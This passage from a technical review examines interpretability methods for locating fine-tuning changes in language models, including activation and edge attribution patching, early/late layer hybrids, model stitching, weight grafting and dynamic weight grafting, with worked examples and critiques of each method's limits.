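The head's direct contribution to the logit difference rose from 2.13 to 5.7. That increase is about 43% of the gap between the models, but copying the head's output recovered only 20%. Later components may respond to the patch and partly cancel its effect, or the final rescaling may reduce that effect. The experiment does not distinguish these possibilities.

The experimenter also copied only the value vectors for heads 20 to 23 in layer 13. This recovered about 0.1, more than copying any one of these heads' outputs. The experimenter took this as a sign that the base model's attention patterns suit the task better than the tuned model's. However, these four heads share one set of values, so the larger effect is unsurprising if the value patch changed all four heads at once while each output patch changed only one. The copied values also combine changes made in layer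 13 with changes inherited from earlier layers. The experiment covered only one sentence structure and did not test heads in combination, so its conclusions are tentative.

### Too many routes to test separately

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that the number of routes grows exponentially with depth. Each component that adds to the stream doubles the number, because a route can go through it or around it. A model with 32 layers, each with an attention part and an MLP, has 2⁶⁴ routes, or about 18 billion billion, without counting heads and token positions separately.

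Researchers can instead choose a few routes that they expect to matter. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied two attention heads that continue repeated text in a two-layer model, starting from a standard explanation of which inputs the heads' queries, keys and values depend on. Keeping only the routes in this explanation accounted for 28.2% of the two heads' effect, so a plausible short list left out most of the effect even in a tiny model. Adding routes over several rounds raised this to 73.5%.

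Another option is to test only single connections between two components, called edges. GPT-2 small has about 10,000 of them, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026), and exact patching needs a separate run for each. Edge attribution patching, which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced, estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward run. The backward run computes the gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each activation on the output measure. The estimate for an edge is

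(new activation − old activation) · gradient

To compare two models, one would take the new activation from the trained model, and the old activation and the gradient from the base model.

This is a linear approximation, so it fails when the effect levels off. For example, if the output rises one for one with an activation until it reaches 2 and then stays there, raising the activation from 0 to 4 gives an estimate of 4 but a real change of 2. On one task, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the real patching effects and tended to be about twice as large. Even so, their method was better overall than a slower one based on real patching at recovering circuits that researchers had worked out by hand. They recommend using it to narrow down the edges, then testing those that remain by real patching.

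The gradient can also be zero. If the output measure is the KL divergence from the base model's own predictions, every edge gets an estimate of zero, because the divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed. A variant called EAP-IG avoids this problem by averaging gradients at several points between the old and the new activation.

### Do connections change more than components?

*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses EAP-IG to follow circuits through fine-tuning. The researchers trained Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of mathematical problems it initially did badly on, such as continuing number sequences, where its accuracy started at 15.7%. At each checkpoint they scored edges by comparing normal prompts with altered ones, and kept the highest-scoring 5%. They counted how many edges and components entered or left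 the circuit between checkpoints, relative to the number in the original circuit.

On three tasks, edges changed at two to three times the rate of components, mostly in the middle layers and rarely in the early ones. Edges also changed more than components in two larger models and under full fine-tuning. Wang, Hu and colleagues contrast this with Prakash and colleagues' study of a box task, in which fine-tuning mainly added components to an existing circuit. The base model was already fairly good at the box task, so the two studies may describe different situations.

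Part of the difference between edges and components may come from how the study counts changes. Suppose that each of 100 heads has 20 edges in the circuit, and that each head loses 10 of them and gains 10 others. The number of edges that entered or left equals the original number of edges, so the rate of change for edges is 100%. The rate for heads is zero because every head is still in the circuit.

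A new edge can also appear when training changed neither of the components it connects. The score multiplies the difference in the sender's output between the two prompts by a gradient that depends on all later layers. If the difference is 2 and the gradient is 0.1, the score is 0.2. If training doubles the effect of a much later layer, the gradient becomes 0.2 and the score 0.4, which may lift the edge into the top 5%. Wang, Hu and colleagues scored each checkpoint separately, without copying activations between checkpoints, so their results show which connections gained or lost importance, but not where the change began. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) also compares edge scores before and after training, so its scores don't show where the change began either.

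The edge changes did help to choose layers for training. Wang, Hu and colleagues gave larger LoRA corrections to the five layers whose edges had changed most. This worked better than giving them to five random layers on all five tasks in the main comparison, by 0.5 to 10.5 percentage points with the smaller corrections. The result is evidence that those layers are useful to train, though other layers might have caused the changes in their edges.

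### What the other routes are held at

The effect of a route depends on the values the experimenter gives everything else. In the attention example, changing the query while everything else keeps its base-model values raises the score gap between "apple" and "computer" from 0 to 2, and attention to "apple" from 0.50 to 0.88, so the route looks important. If other trained components had already created a gap of 3, the same change would raise attention only from 0.95 to 0.99, and the route would look almost irrelevant.

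The result also depends on whether other heads can change in response. When Wang, Variengien and colleagues disabled the three main heads that copy "Mary" to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. Freezing the other heads prevents this compensation, so the experiment measures the chosen heads' direct contribution, which can be much larger than the drop from disabling them.

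The replacement value can create effects of its own. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on prompts that ended with a number and a hyphen, as at the start of a range, and the model continued with another number 88.1% of the time. Giving one head activations from a prompt with a different number left the rate almost unchanged at 88.0%, but adding random noise to the head's input reduced it to 82.5%. The head may help the model recognize that a number is present without affecting which number comes next. Activations from another model on the same prompt are less arbitrary than noise, but when they reach only one receiver, they can still create a combination of activations that neither model would produce.

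## Combining the early layers of one model with the late layers of the other

Patching single routes works best when there are few candidates to test. A coarser experiment copies the base model's complete state at one layer into the trained model and tests whether the trained model's late layers still have their effect. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Yifan Zhou measured the effect of the late layers after each model's early layers and compared the results.

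### The four combinations

Zhou gave both models the same prompt and had each add its most likely token, one at a time, until their choices differed. The text before that point is identical, so the experimenter can exchange the models' states position by position. If the trained model's next token is "The" and the base model's is a line break, a hybrid's score is the logit for "The" minus the logit for the line break. A higher score means the hybrid favors the trained model's token more.

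Write Y(late, early) for this score, where each part comes from either the base or the trained model. Replacing the base model's late layers with trained ones has two possible effects:

- **On base input:** Y(trained, base) − Y(base, base)
- **On trained input:** Y(trained, trained) − Y(base, trained)

The interaction is the second effect minus the first, and equals the mediated interaction in mediation analysis. All four combinations use the trained model's final rescaling and output matrix, so changes to these do not count as a late effect.

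Zhou ran this test on five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. The cut was at about 60% of each model's depth, and the 600 prompts covered conversation, formatting and safety. On average, the trained late layers raised the score by 0.76 logits when their input came from the base model's early layers and by 2.44 when it came from the trained model's. The difference between these effects, the interaction, was 1.68 (95% confidence interval 1.60 to 1.76). It was positive in every pair, from 1.25 in Llama to 2.53 in Mistral.

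The complete trained model scored 4.99 logits higher than the base model, which is enough to work out all four averages relative to the base model:

| | Base early layers | Trained early layers |
|---|---|---|
| Base late layers | 0 | 2.55 |
| Trained late layers | 0.76 | 4.99 |

The early layers alone therefore account for about 51% of the difference, the late layers alone for 15%, and the interaction for 34%. Zhou concentrates on the late layers, but the early layers' share is at least as important for locating the change. An experimenter who had only tested the trained model with the base model's late layers would have seen the score fall by 2.44, and might have attributed half of the difference to the late layers.

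Replacing the late layers changed the most likely token about equally often on base input (48.6% of cases) and on trained input (52.9%). But it made the trained model's token the most likely one in only 22.3% of cases on base input, compared with 51.3% on trained input. More than half of the changes on base input therefore led to some other token.

### What each result allows one to conclude

A positive interaction means that the trained late layers shift the output more toward the trained model's choice when they follow the trained early layers. An explanation that covers only the late layers is then incomplete, because a change in the early layers contributes to their effect. The interaction does not identify that change. Without the trained early layers, the trained late layers still added 0.76 logits on average.

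If the interaction is close to zero and the late effect is large on both inputs, the late change doesn't depend on changes in the early layers. It works on a state the base model already produced, so we can look for its cause in the late layers' own weights. The early layers may still have changed and may add an effect of their own.

The interaction is also zero if the late layers have no effect on either input, so it is hard to interpret without the late effect on base input. A negative interaction can arise when the effects of the two halves overlap. For example, if either half alone raised the score from 0 to 3 and both together raised it to 4, the late effect would be 3 on base input and 1 on trained input, for an interaction of −2.

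### Seven descendants of one model

Zhou tested whether larger late changes depend more on the early changes that training made along with them. The test used 1,400 prompts and seven models trained from Llama-3.1-8B, counting the last 13 of 32 layers as late. The interaction between early and late changes ranged from −0.54 logits for OpenMath2, a model fine-tuned on mathematics, to 2.20 for the final version of Tulu 3, a general assistant. It was also strongly positive for Meta's own instruction-tuned version, the assistant Hermes-3, and a reasoning model from DeepSeek.

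For some of these models, separate results on instruction and formatting prompts show where the interaction comes from. The last row gives OpenMath2's results on mathematical prompts.

| Model | Late effect on base input | Late effect on trained input | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | 1.07 | 2.20 | 1.13 |
| Tulu 3, final | 1.04 | 2.41 | 1.37 |
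| Meta's instruction-tuned version | 1.02 | 2.07 | 1.05 |
| OpenMath2 | 1.41 | 1.05 | −0.36 |
| OpenMath2, mathematics | 3.43 | 3.28 | −0.15 |

OpenMath2's late layers have by far the largest effect, which is on mathematics, and they work at least as well after the base model's early layers as after their own. The 95% interval for the interaction between early and late layers runs from −0.45 to 0.13, so the interaction may well be zero. A large late effect therefore doesn't have to depend on fine-tuned early layers. Zhou suggests that the base model already did much of the mathematical computation needed and that fine-tuning mainly trained the late layers to use it, but did not test this explanation.

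One weakness of these comparisons is that the models first disagree with the base model at different places and over different tokens, so the rows do not cover the same choices. When Zhou matched the cases by type of prompt, position and type of token, the interaction was still 1.34 logits higher for the instruction-following models than for OpenMath2.

Further training does not always produce an interaction. Zhou trained Llama-3.1-8B on more code and, separately, on more biomedical text, and each run lowered prediction error in its own field by almost 5%. On the general prompts, the interactions were close to zero (−0.002 and 0.018). But the biomedical model had an interaction of 0.28 on biomedical prompts, so testing only general prompts can miss a dependence.

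For Tulu 3, Zhou also scored every checkpoint on the same tokens, taken from the places where the base and final models first disagreed. The interaction reached 29% of its final value after supervised fine-tuning and 84% after DPO, compared with 40% and 85% in OLMo 2. These figures don't establish that DPO created most of the dependence, because the scored tokens are the final model's choices. Tulu 3 preferred them in only 57% of cases after supervised fine-tuning, so an earlier checkpoint would tend to score lower anyway. Each checkpoint also contains the effects of all previous training phases.

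### The same answers, requested in two ways

Released models differ in too many ways to show why one has a larger interaction than another. Zhou therefore trained pairs of models to give identical answers to the same problems, in plain text, reversed text, JSON or XML. One model in each pair learned from examples with format instructions in ordinary language, and the other from examples that instead used an invented code, such as "DAX", which meant nothing to the base model. Both models had the same number of examples (1,928), number of updates and LoRA settings.

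Zhou trained three such pairs from Qwen3-4B and three from Llama-3.1-8B, each with a different random seed. The score compared the first token of the correct answer with a wrong token that the base model favored. It used the same two tokens for both models in a pair, which avoids the weakness in the comparison of released models.

The interaction was higher with invented codes in all six pairs, by 3.05, 9.50 and 4.13 logits for Qwen (5.56 on average) and by 2.09, 3.72 and 6.73 for Llama (4.18 on average). Every model used the requested format at least 99.8% of the time, so worse learning does not explain the difference. The LoRA corrections were also of similar size.

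The base model can presumably already represent a request for JSON, but it has to learn what "DAX" means. If the early layers learn this and the late layers use it, the late layers will depend more on the early layers for "DAX" than for a JSON request. That would explain the direction of the difference, though the experiment does not show what the early layers learned.

In two of the three Llama pairs, the interaction with invented codes was negative, and the difference was positive only because the interaction with ordinary instructions was even lower. So learning a code raised the interaction but did not always make the late layers more effective after their own early layers. Counting only the correct token's logit lowered the average difference for Qwen from 5.56 to 2.15, so more than half of it came from changes in the wrong token's logit. For Llama, the average hardly changed, from 4.18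 to 4.13.

### What the early layers supply

Zhou split five descendants of Llama-3.1-8B near the end, at layer 29, to study what is missing when the base model supplies the early state. Adding the full difference between the trained and base states closed 93% of the gap between the hybrid and the trained model. Keeping only 256 of the difference's 4,096 dimensions closed 63%, while random changes of the same size did not help. Differences from the wrong descendant also had some effect, so these dimensions are not specific to one model's training.

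In three model families, Zhou combined the trained model's final layers with the base model's earlier layers. Giving the middle MLPs their trained weights then raised the score by 1.71 logits, a third of the 5.15 gained by supplying the complete trained state. Changes in the middle MLPs therefore seem to explain part of the gap, and the rest must come from attention, other layers or combinations of these.

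### Checks on the method

A hybrid could fail simply because training changed the format of the internal state by rotating it. To test this, Zhou estimated a rotation between the two models' states on half of the prompts and applied it to the other half. The average interaction was 1.61 without the correction and 1.62 with it, so a single rotation of the whole state does not explain the result. The correction could not rescale the state, so it could not hide a real change that way.

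The interaction in the five main pairs was 1.70 with the base model's output step and 1.68 with the trained model's, so the output step made little difference either. In a separate check, Zhou moved the base state gradually toward the trained state, and the effect grew smoothly. Random changes of the same size produced an interaction about 31% as large, so most of the effect depends on the particular changes that training made.

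At randomly chosen later disagreements between the models, the interaction was 1.01, or 56% of its value at first disagreements in the same four families. When Zhou scored the same two tokens before the point of disagreement, the interaction was only 0.06. It was about 1.5 when either model had written all of the preceding text. The effect therefore occurs at real disagreements in general, but measuring only first disagreements overstates its usual size.

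The choice of prompts affects the late layers' own contribution more than it affects the interaction. On a set of mostly factual questions and arithmetic problems, the interaction was 1.81, close to the main result. But on base input, the trained late layers lowered the score by 1.18 logits for this set, after raising it by 0.76 for the main prompts.

Zhou also moved the cut, and the interaction stayed positive for every cut from 40% of the way through the model to just before the last layer. It was 52% of its value at the main cut when only the last three layers counted as late, and 23% when only the last layer did. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on a lucky choice of layer. The split is also coarse. In Llama, a change in layer 25 counts as late with the main cut but as early when only the last three layers are late.

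### From one token to a whole answer

These scores describe a choice between two tokens. In the Llama pair, 59% of first disagreements were at the first generated token, so many of them concern how a reply begins. The prompts also lacked the special formatting that chat models normally receive.

To test whether such choices matter, Zhou had Meta's instruction-tuned model solve school mathematics problems. At a point where it and the base model disagreed on the next token, Zhou forced it to use either its own token or the base model's, then let it finish. It got 74.9% of answers right with its own token and 71.7% with the base model's. Tulu 3 scored 80.9% and 78.4%. The choice of token can evidently affect the final answer, but the trained model wrote the rest of each answer, so the experiment does not show how well a hybrid would write a whole answer.

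In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested complete answers from models that process both images and text. They divided the layers into early, middle and late thirds, and moved thirds from a model trained with reinforcement learning into its predecessor, which had supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. The middle and late thirds improved reasoning, which suggests that the changes in those layers can work on the output of the predecessor's early layers. Freezing the middle or late third during reinforcement learning removed most of the gains, while freezing the early third had a much weaker effect.

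The apparent size of the late layers' role also depends on the measurement. In *The Convergence Gap*, Zhou (2026) used per-layer readouts to measure the KL divergence between each layer's next-token prediction and the model's final one. Instruction-tuned models settled on their final predictions later than base models. Putting trained late MLPs into the base model reproduced some of this delay, raising the divergence in the last fifth of the layers by 0.34 nats. Early and middle MLPs slightly lowered it. But in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, late MLPs alone raised the base model's score for the trained model's token by only 0.004 logits. Trained late MLPs can therefore make a base model settle later while barely moving it toward the trained model's choice.

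### Model stitching

Joining parts of two networks is an older technique called model stitching. As *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes it, the experimenter usually trains a small connecting layer that converts the first network's states into a form the second can use. To test whether networks represent images in compatible ways, *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) joined image classifiers trained from different random starting weights, and found almost no loss of accuracy at any layer.

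A trained connecting layer can make a change harder to locate because it can perform some of the computation itself. *Model Stitching* (2023) found high accuracy even for some joins between layers at different depths. One explanation it offers is that the connecting layer gives the second network a state that differs from the expected one but still leads to the right answer.

Layers from two models that share the same base can often be joined without a connecting layer. *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) combined the middle layers of a mathematics model with the first and last layers of a model trained on another language. Averaging the layers near each join did not help significantly, probably because the fine-tuning had been too short for the models' internal states to diverge much.

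Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, also joined models without a connecting layer, but scored them on two tasks with known answers. One task was to judge whether German textbook summaries came from a human or an AI, and the other was to judge negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The score, called d′, is 0 if a model cannot distinguish the two classes, positive if it tends to rank them correctly and negative if it tends to reverse them. The table shows results for Apertus, an open model with 32 layers, before and after supervised fine-tuning.

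| Task and place of the cut | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Base early, fine-tuned late | Fine-tuned early, base late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship, after layer 8 | 0.43 | −0.04 | 0.59 | −0.50 |
| Negation, after layer 8 | −0.87 | 4.15 | 4.15 | 1.21 |
| Negation, after layer 12 | −0.87 | 4.15 | 1.33 | 4.15 |

Fine-tuning made the authorship judgments worse, and the changes to the first eight layers account for this. Replacing those layers in the base model with the fine-tuned ones lowered the score by 0.93, about twice as much as the full fine-tuning did. The fine-tuned late layers did not lower the score, whether the early layers came from the base model or the fine-tuned one.

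The negation results show how much can depend on where the cut is. The fine-tuned late layers alone fully repair the judgments when the cut is after layer 8, but the fine-tuned early layers alone do so when it is after layer 12. Layers 9 to 12 evidently matter most, and they count as late in the first test and early in the second. Several of these scores are also at 4.15, the highest possible value for 300 pairs of statements. Scores at this maximum can't reflect any further improvement, so an interaction calculated from them would be misleading.

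The authorship results need more caution. One hybrid, with a single fine-tuned layer followed by 31 base layers, scored 0.73, better than either original model. Laubrock also tested hybrids of the same models on a factual task that fine-tuning had hardly affected. All of them scored close to the originals, so joining models does not disrupt every judgment. But the models were good at that task and close to chance on the textbook summaries, where a small disturbance can easily change how the texts are ranked. On short chat messages, Apertus's first eight fine-tuned layers were not enough to reproduce the decline, but the first 16 were.

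## Copying weights from one model into the other

Copying weights directly tests for a local change, because the copied weights act on input from the base model. A copied activation also includes the effects of changes in all earlier layers. Weight copying can also produce hybrids that a single cut between early and late layers can't, such as a base model with trained weights only in layer 12 or in a single attention head.

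### Grafting a few thousand weights

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, called this kind of copying grafting. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a text model from 2019, on 13 classification tasks, then looked for a small set of weights that would carry each new skill into the original model. A mask γ is 1 for every weight they copied and 0 for the rest:

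grafted weight = base weight + γ × (trained weight − base weight)

They chose the mask by starting with the weights that had changed most and adjusting the selection over 100 steps of gradient descent to reduce errors on the task. With 4,096 training examples per class, copying fewer than 8,500 weights, or 0.01% of the total, preserved at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy on each task. Copying the same number of most-changed weights without the search worked much worse, so the size of a weight's change was a poor guide to its importance.

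The 95% is the grafted model's accuracy divided by the fine-tuned model's, not the share of the fine-tuning gain that grafting recovered. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, the fine-tuned model scored 88.0% and the grafted one 84.7%, a ratio of 96%. If the original model was guessing at 50% accuracy, grafting recovered 34.7 of the 38 points gained, or 91%. The two models agreed on only 89% of the questions. The grafted model was also much less overconfident, with an average gap between its confidence and its accuracy of 1.0 points instead of 10.2. A few thousand weights were therefore enough to reproduce most of the accuracy, but the other changes from fine-tuning also affected the model's behavior.

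The search used labeled examples of the task and could pick any 8,500 of about 85 million weights, so it may have found a set that solves the task differently from the fully fine-tuned model. Panigrahi and colleagues also report results on biases, the constants that a layer adds after multiplying by a matrix. Training only the biases works about as well as full fine-tuning (92.4% against 92.3% on a sentiment task), but copying the biases from a fully fine-tuned model into the original one did not transfer the skill. Being able to teach a model a task by training one part of it therefore doesn't show that full fine-tuning puts the skill in that part.

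Whether a small region exists also depends on the training method. Panigrahi and colleagues mostly used plain stochastic gradient descent. When they fine-tuned on a single task with AdamW, a widely used optimizer, no small graft performed well until they added a penalty on the total movement of the weights. For most tasks, the successful grafts lay mostly in the middle layers. They consisted mainly of the matrices that compute attention values, the first matrix of each MLP, and the parameters of the rescaling steps.

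### Weight patching for single heads and neurons

Sun and colleagues copied the weights of one attention head or one MLP neuron at a time from an instruction-tuned model into its base model. They studied Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. They took their instructions from IFEval, a test that uses instructions a program can check, such as writing the whole answer in capital letters.

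Obeying such an instruction takes many tokens, so the researchers scored an internal state instead of one word. They ran the tuned model on several hundred prompts with and without the instruction, subtracted the residual streams at a fixed token position, and averaged the differences to get one "instruction direction" per layer. They added each layer's direction to the base model's stream and chose the layer where this did most to make the model obey. The chosen layer was 17 of 28 in the smallest model, 20 of 32 in the next and 27 of 40 in the largest.

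Write F for the similarity between a model's state at the chosen layer and the instruction direction. A component's restoration score is the average over prompts of

[F(base with the component's trained weights) − F(base)] / [F(trained) − F(base)]

If F is 0.2 in the base model, 0.6 in the trained model and 0.3 after the swap, the score is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. The score measures recovery of an internal state rather than of behavior, so a component that helps the model obey in some other way doesn't raise it. Components after the chosen layer can't affect F, so Sun and colleagues judged those by how close swapping them brought the next-token predictions to the trained model's.

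The instruction direction was reliable for only six kinds of instruction: capital letters, no commas, a title, several sections, quotation marks around the answer, and a number of highlighted sections. The directions for the other IFEval instructions were too weak to use. The results therefore cover only format instructions with a strong internal direction.

A neuron in these models computes two numbers from the stream, called the gate and the up value. It passes the gate through a nonlinear function, multiplies the result by the up value, and adds a fixed direction to the stream, scaled by that product. The experimenters swapped all the weights involved: one column of the gate matrix, one column of the up matrix, and the row of the down matrix that holds the direction.

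For a head, they swapped only the query matrix and the final output matrix. In the two newer models, several heads share keys and values, so swapping those would have changed more than one head. That reason doesn't apply to Llama-2-13B, where each head has its own keys and values. The omission could matter, since Panigrahi and colleagues' grafts often included value matrices. It can also distort a score. If training rotated a head's values and undid the rotation in the output matrix, the two changes would cancel, but copying only the output matrix would change what the head does.

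### Estimating the effect of a swap

A model with 3 billion parameters has about 229,000 neurons, and testing each one takes a separate hybrid. Sun and colleagues therefore also used a first-order approximation, which applies the idea of edge attribution patching to weights. It estimates the numerator of the score as

sum over the component's weights of (trained weight − base weight) × gradient

where the gradient is the rate at which F changes with that weight in the base model. For example, if training changes two weights by 0.2 and −0.1, and their gradients are 0.5 and 0.3, the estimate is 0.10 − 0.03 = 0.07. With a gap of 0.4 between the two models, the estimated score is 0.175.

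The table compares the approximation with exact swaps, averaged over the six kinds of instruction. The first two numeric columns show how much the two methods' top-ranked lists overlap.

| Model | Top 20 heads | Top 1,000 neurons | Time for exact neuron swaps | Time for the approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66% | 80% | 25 hours | 6 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 53% | 5.6 days | 5 seconds |
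| Llama-2-13B | 66% | 49% | 20 days | 28 seconds |

In the largest model, the approximation missed about half of the 1,000 most important neurons. One likely cause is that it treats each weight's effect as separate, although a neuron multiplies its gate by its up value. If we ignore the nonlinear function and both numbers rise from 1 to 2, their product rises by 3, but the linear estimate is 2. If both rise from 0 to 1, the product rises by 1, but the estimate is 0. Sun and colleagues ran exact swaps mainly for heads, so their maps of important neurons mostly rely on the approximation.

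### Early neurons and middle-layer heads

Sun and colleagues also copied activations between the two models and scored the results with the same instruction direction. On the capital-letters task, activation patching picked out heads in the middle layers, along with nearby neurons, while weight patching picked out neurons in the early layers. The two lists barely overlapped. The pattern was similar in all three models.

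One would expect this if training changed the early neurons' own weights, and the middle-layer heads behaved differently mostly because their inputs changed. Copying the heads' weights into the base model then has little effect, because the base model's early layers never produce the new signal.

Further tests fit this explanation. Removing a few of the heads that activation patching ranked highest sharply reduced performance, but restoring the same heads in the base model recovered little of it. The early neurons that weight patching ranked highest had strong effects in both tests, as did neurons after the layer where the researchers measured the instruction direction. Restoring heads after that layer again recovered little.

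The loss from removing a head shows the effect of training only if removal means resetting the head to its base weights, since disabling it also removes what it did before training. The weak recovery from restoring heads may be because they depend on changed input, or because they depend on the trained keys and values that the swap left out. Running a head's complete trained weights on the tuned model's stream would help distinguish these explanations.

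Sun and colleagues then traced inputs backward from each of the 20 heads that activation patching had ranked highest. For each head, they found the 200 neurons whose weight changes contributed most to the input the head needed, and compared them with the neurons that weight patching had picked directly. Averaged over the six kinds of instruction, the overlap was 54% to 57% for the best-matching head, depending on the model, and 34% to 37% across all 20 heads. In the smallest model, the overlap for the best-matching head ranged from 41% for instructions about several sections to 78% for those about capital letters.

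Two random lists would share very few neurons, so the overlap supports the idea that the early neurons feed the heads. But the overlap is not fully independent evidence, because the scores in both lists come from multiplying the same weight changes by gradients of the same instruction measure. A neuron that scores highly on one list will therefore tend to score highly on the other.

A test on actual answers is more persuasive. The researchers copied the top 5% of heads and neurons into each base model and counted how often it obeyed the instructions. Copying these components recovered a substantial part of the tuned model's performance, and those chosen by weight patching consistently did better than those chosen by activation patching. The neurons were also partly specific to the kind of instruction, as copying the 2,000 highest-ranked early neurons for one kind usually helped most with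 that kind.

### Different weights for different tokens

A stage may have changed in a way that matters only at certain tokens. Nief and colleagues developed dynamic weight grafting to test this. A transformer can process a text one token at a time, storing each token's keys and values for later tokens to use. The experimenter can therefore change the weights between tokens:

1. Choose which components should have trained weights for the next token.
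2. Process that token with those trained weights, and base weights everywhere else.
3. Store its keys and values, put the base weights back, and continue with the next token.

They fine-tuned four models on facts about 1,000 invented films. Each film had two actors, and ten templates turned each film's record into short articles, questions and answers. They tested the models on completing sentences such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". An answer counted as correct if the right name was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

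Nief and colleagues wanted to know when the model retrieves the fact. It might add information about the co-star to the stream while processing "Brad Pitt", which they call enrichment, or retrieve the name at the last token before the answer, which they call recall. To test enrichment, they used the trained weights in every layer, but only for the first actor's name. To test recall, they used the trained weights only for the last token.

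| Model | Parameters | Layers | Recall | Trained weights everywhere except the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 | 2.2 billion | 18 | Strong, 53% correct | Near zero |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.2 billion | 16 | Strong | Near zero |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 32 | Weaker | Near zero |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 48 | Weaker | Much better than the others |

With trained weights at only the name and the last token, all four models came close to the accuracy of full fine-tuning, so these two positions together are almost sufficient. To test whether they were also necessary, the researchers used trained weights for every token except those two. Accuracy fell to almost zero in all four models, about the same as before fine-tuning.

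This complement test shows that a model needs trained weights at one or both positions, but not which. The last column of the table distinguishes these cases. With trained weights everywhere except the last token, Gemma, Llama and Pythia gave almost no correct answers, but GPT-2 XL still gave many. Nief and colleagues suggest that in a model like GPT-2 XL, tokens between the name and the end can extract the fact and pass it on. Their conclusion that either route alone can be enough therefore applies only to particular models and sentences. For this sentence, Gemma, Llama and Pythia could not rely on enrichment alone.

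Each route alone also became weaker when training used a learning rate ten times lower, no weight decay and some ordinary text mixed in. Similarly, Loos and Eberle found that a higher learning rate made each of two sets of changes nearly sufficient alone for answering in German. In a less artificial test, Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about films released after the model. The name and the last token together again recovered nearly everything, but each alone recovered less than with the invented films.

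### Separating a new fact from a new task

Using all the trained weights at one token shows where in the text a change has its effect, but not which stage of the model is responsible. Nief and colleagues therefore also swapped individual components. One difficulty is that fine-tuning teaches a model both the facts and how to answer this type of question.

To separate the two, they used a known weakness of language models: learning that A starred with B does not teach a model that B starred with A. They trained a "task" model on only one order of the names and a "relation" model on both orders, then tested both models on the order the task model had never seen. Both had learned to recognize the type of question, but only the relation model had learned the answer.

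They copied weights from the relation model into the task model at the last token. In Gemma and Llama, copying the attention output matrix and the MLPs from only the last quarter of the layers restored most of the relation model's accuracy. Adding the query, key and value matrices made little difference. Copying the MLPs without the output matrix lowered accuracy by 29%.

The task model already had attention weights suited to the question, so this result doesn't show that training left the rest of attention unchanged. To test whether those weights mattered, the researchers built a hybrid of three models. They started with the original model and copied in the task model's attention at the first actor's name and at the last token. For the last token in the second half of the layers, they also copied in the relation model's output matrices and MLPs. This hybrid recovered 63%. Recall appears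 to use attention that has learned the task, together with late output matrices and MLPs that have learned the specific fact.

The result is more specific than most because the task model controls for everything that training on similar sentences would change. But its scope is narrow, since the models were small, the facts took a single step to retrieve, and recall was much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia. Some hybrids also gave most of their probability to common words such as "the", which suggests that mixing weights can make a model uncertain in a way that neither original model is.

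### Swapping blocks of layers

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* swapped whole blocks of layers between base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 and Mistral. For OLMo 2 13B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, replacing the first 20% of the layers lowered the score by 0.001, replacing the last 20% lowered it by 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. According to the paper, this suggests that the middle layers absorb new knowledge while the late layers are more closely tied to their neighbors.

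The differences are too small to support that. On a test of 1,000 questions, they would amount to one, two and three answers. According to the paper, the same general shape appeared on other tests and models, which is better evidence than these three numbers. But MMLU mostly measures knowledge from before fine-tuning, so there may be little change to locate. A test such as IFEval, where fine-tuning usually makes a large difference, would be more informative, but the swapping experiment did not include it.

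A second experiment put LoRA corrections in only one part of the model. For OLMo 2 7B, training the second of five equal blocks gave 37.5% accuracy on school mathematics problems, compared with 28% when the corrections covered every layer. In the 13B model, training the middle three blocks worked best, giving 30% compared with 27% for every layer. These results help in choosing which layers to train, but they don't show where ordinary fine-tuning made its important changes. Panigrahi and colleagues' results with biases show that the two locations can differ. In the 13B model, the weights moved most in the final layers, about twice as far as in the early ones.

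### Adding one stage or removing one

Researchers can copy weights in either direction, as they can with activations. An **add-one design** starts from the base model and replaces a single stage's weights with the trained ones. A **remove-one design** starts from the trained model and restores a single stage's base weights. In a model with 32 layers, each design requires 32 hybrid models, one per layer.

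The two designs can disagree completely when the stages interact. Suppose that training raises a score from 0 to 1 by changing two stages:

| How the two changes work | Score after adding either one | Loss after removing either one |
|---|---|---|
| Each contributes half | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The model needs both | 0 | 1 |
| Either one is enough | 1 | 0 |

When training changes two stages, an experimenter can miss both changes by testing in only one direction. If the new behavior needs both changes, copying one trained stage at a time into the original model won't produce it. If either change is sufficient, neither is necessary, so the behavior will remain when the experimenter restores one original stage at a time in the trained model.

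The two stages need not be symmetrical, because a change in the late stage may affect the output only when the early stage has changed too. Suppose that an early stage writes a signal s, and a late stage multiplies it by g to produce the output. Training raises s from 0 to 1 and g from 1 to 2, so the output rises from 0 to 2. Copying only the trained late stage into the base model gives 2 × 0 = 0, but copying the base late stage into the trained model lowers the output from 2 to 1. The effect was milder in Zhou's instruction-tuned models, whose late layers had about three times as much effect after trained early layers as after base ones.

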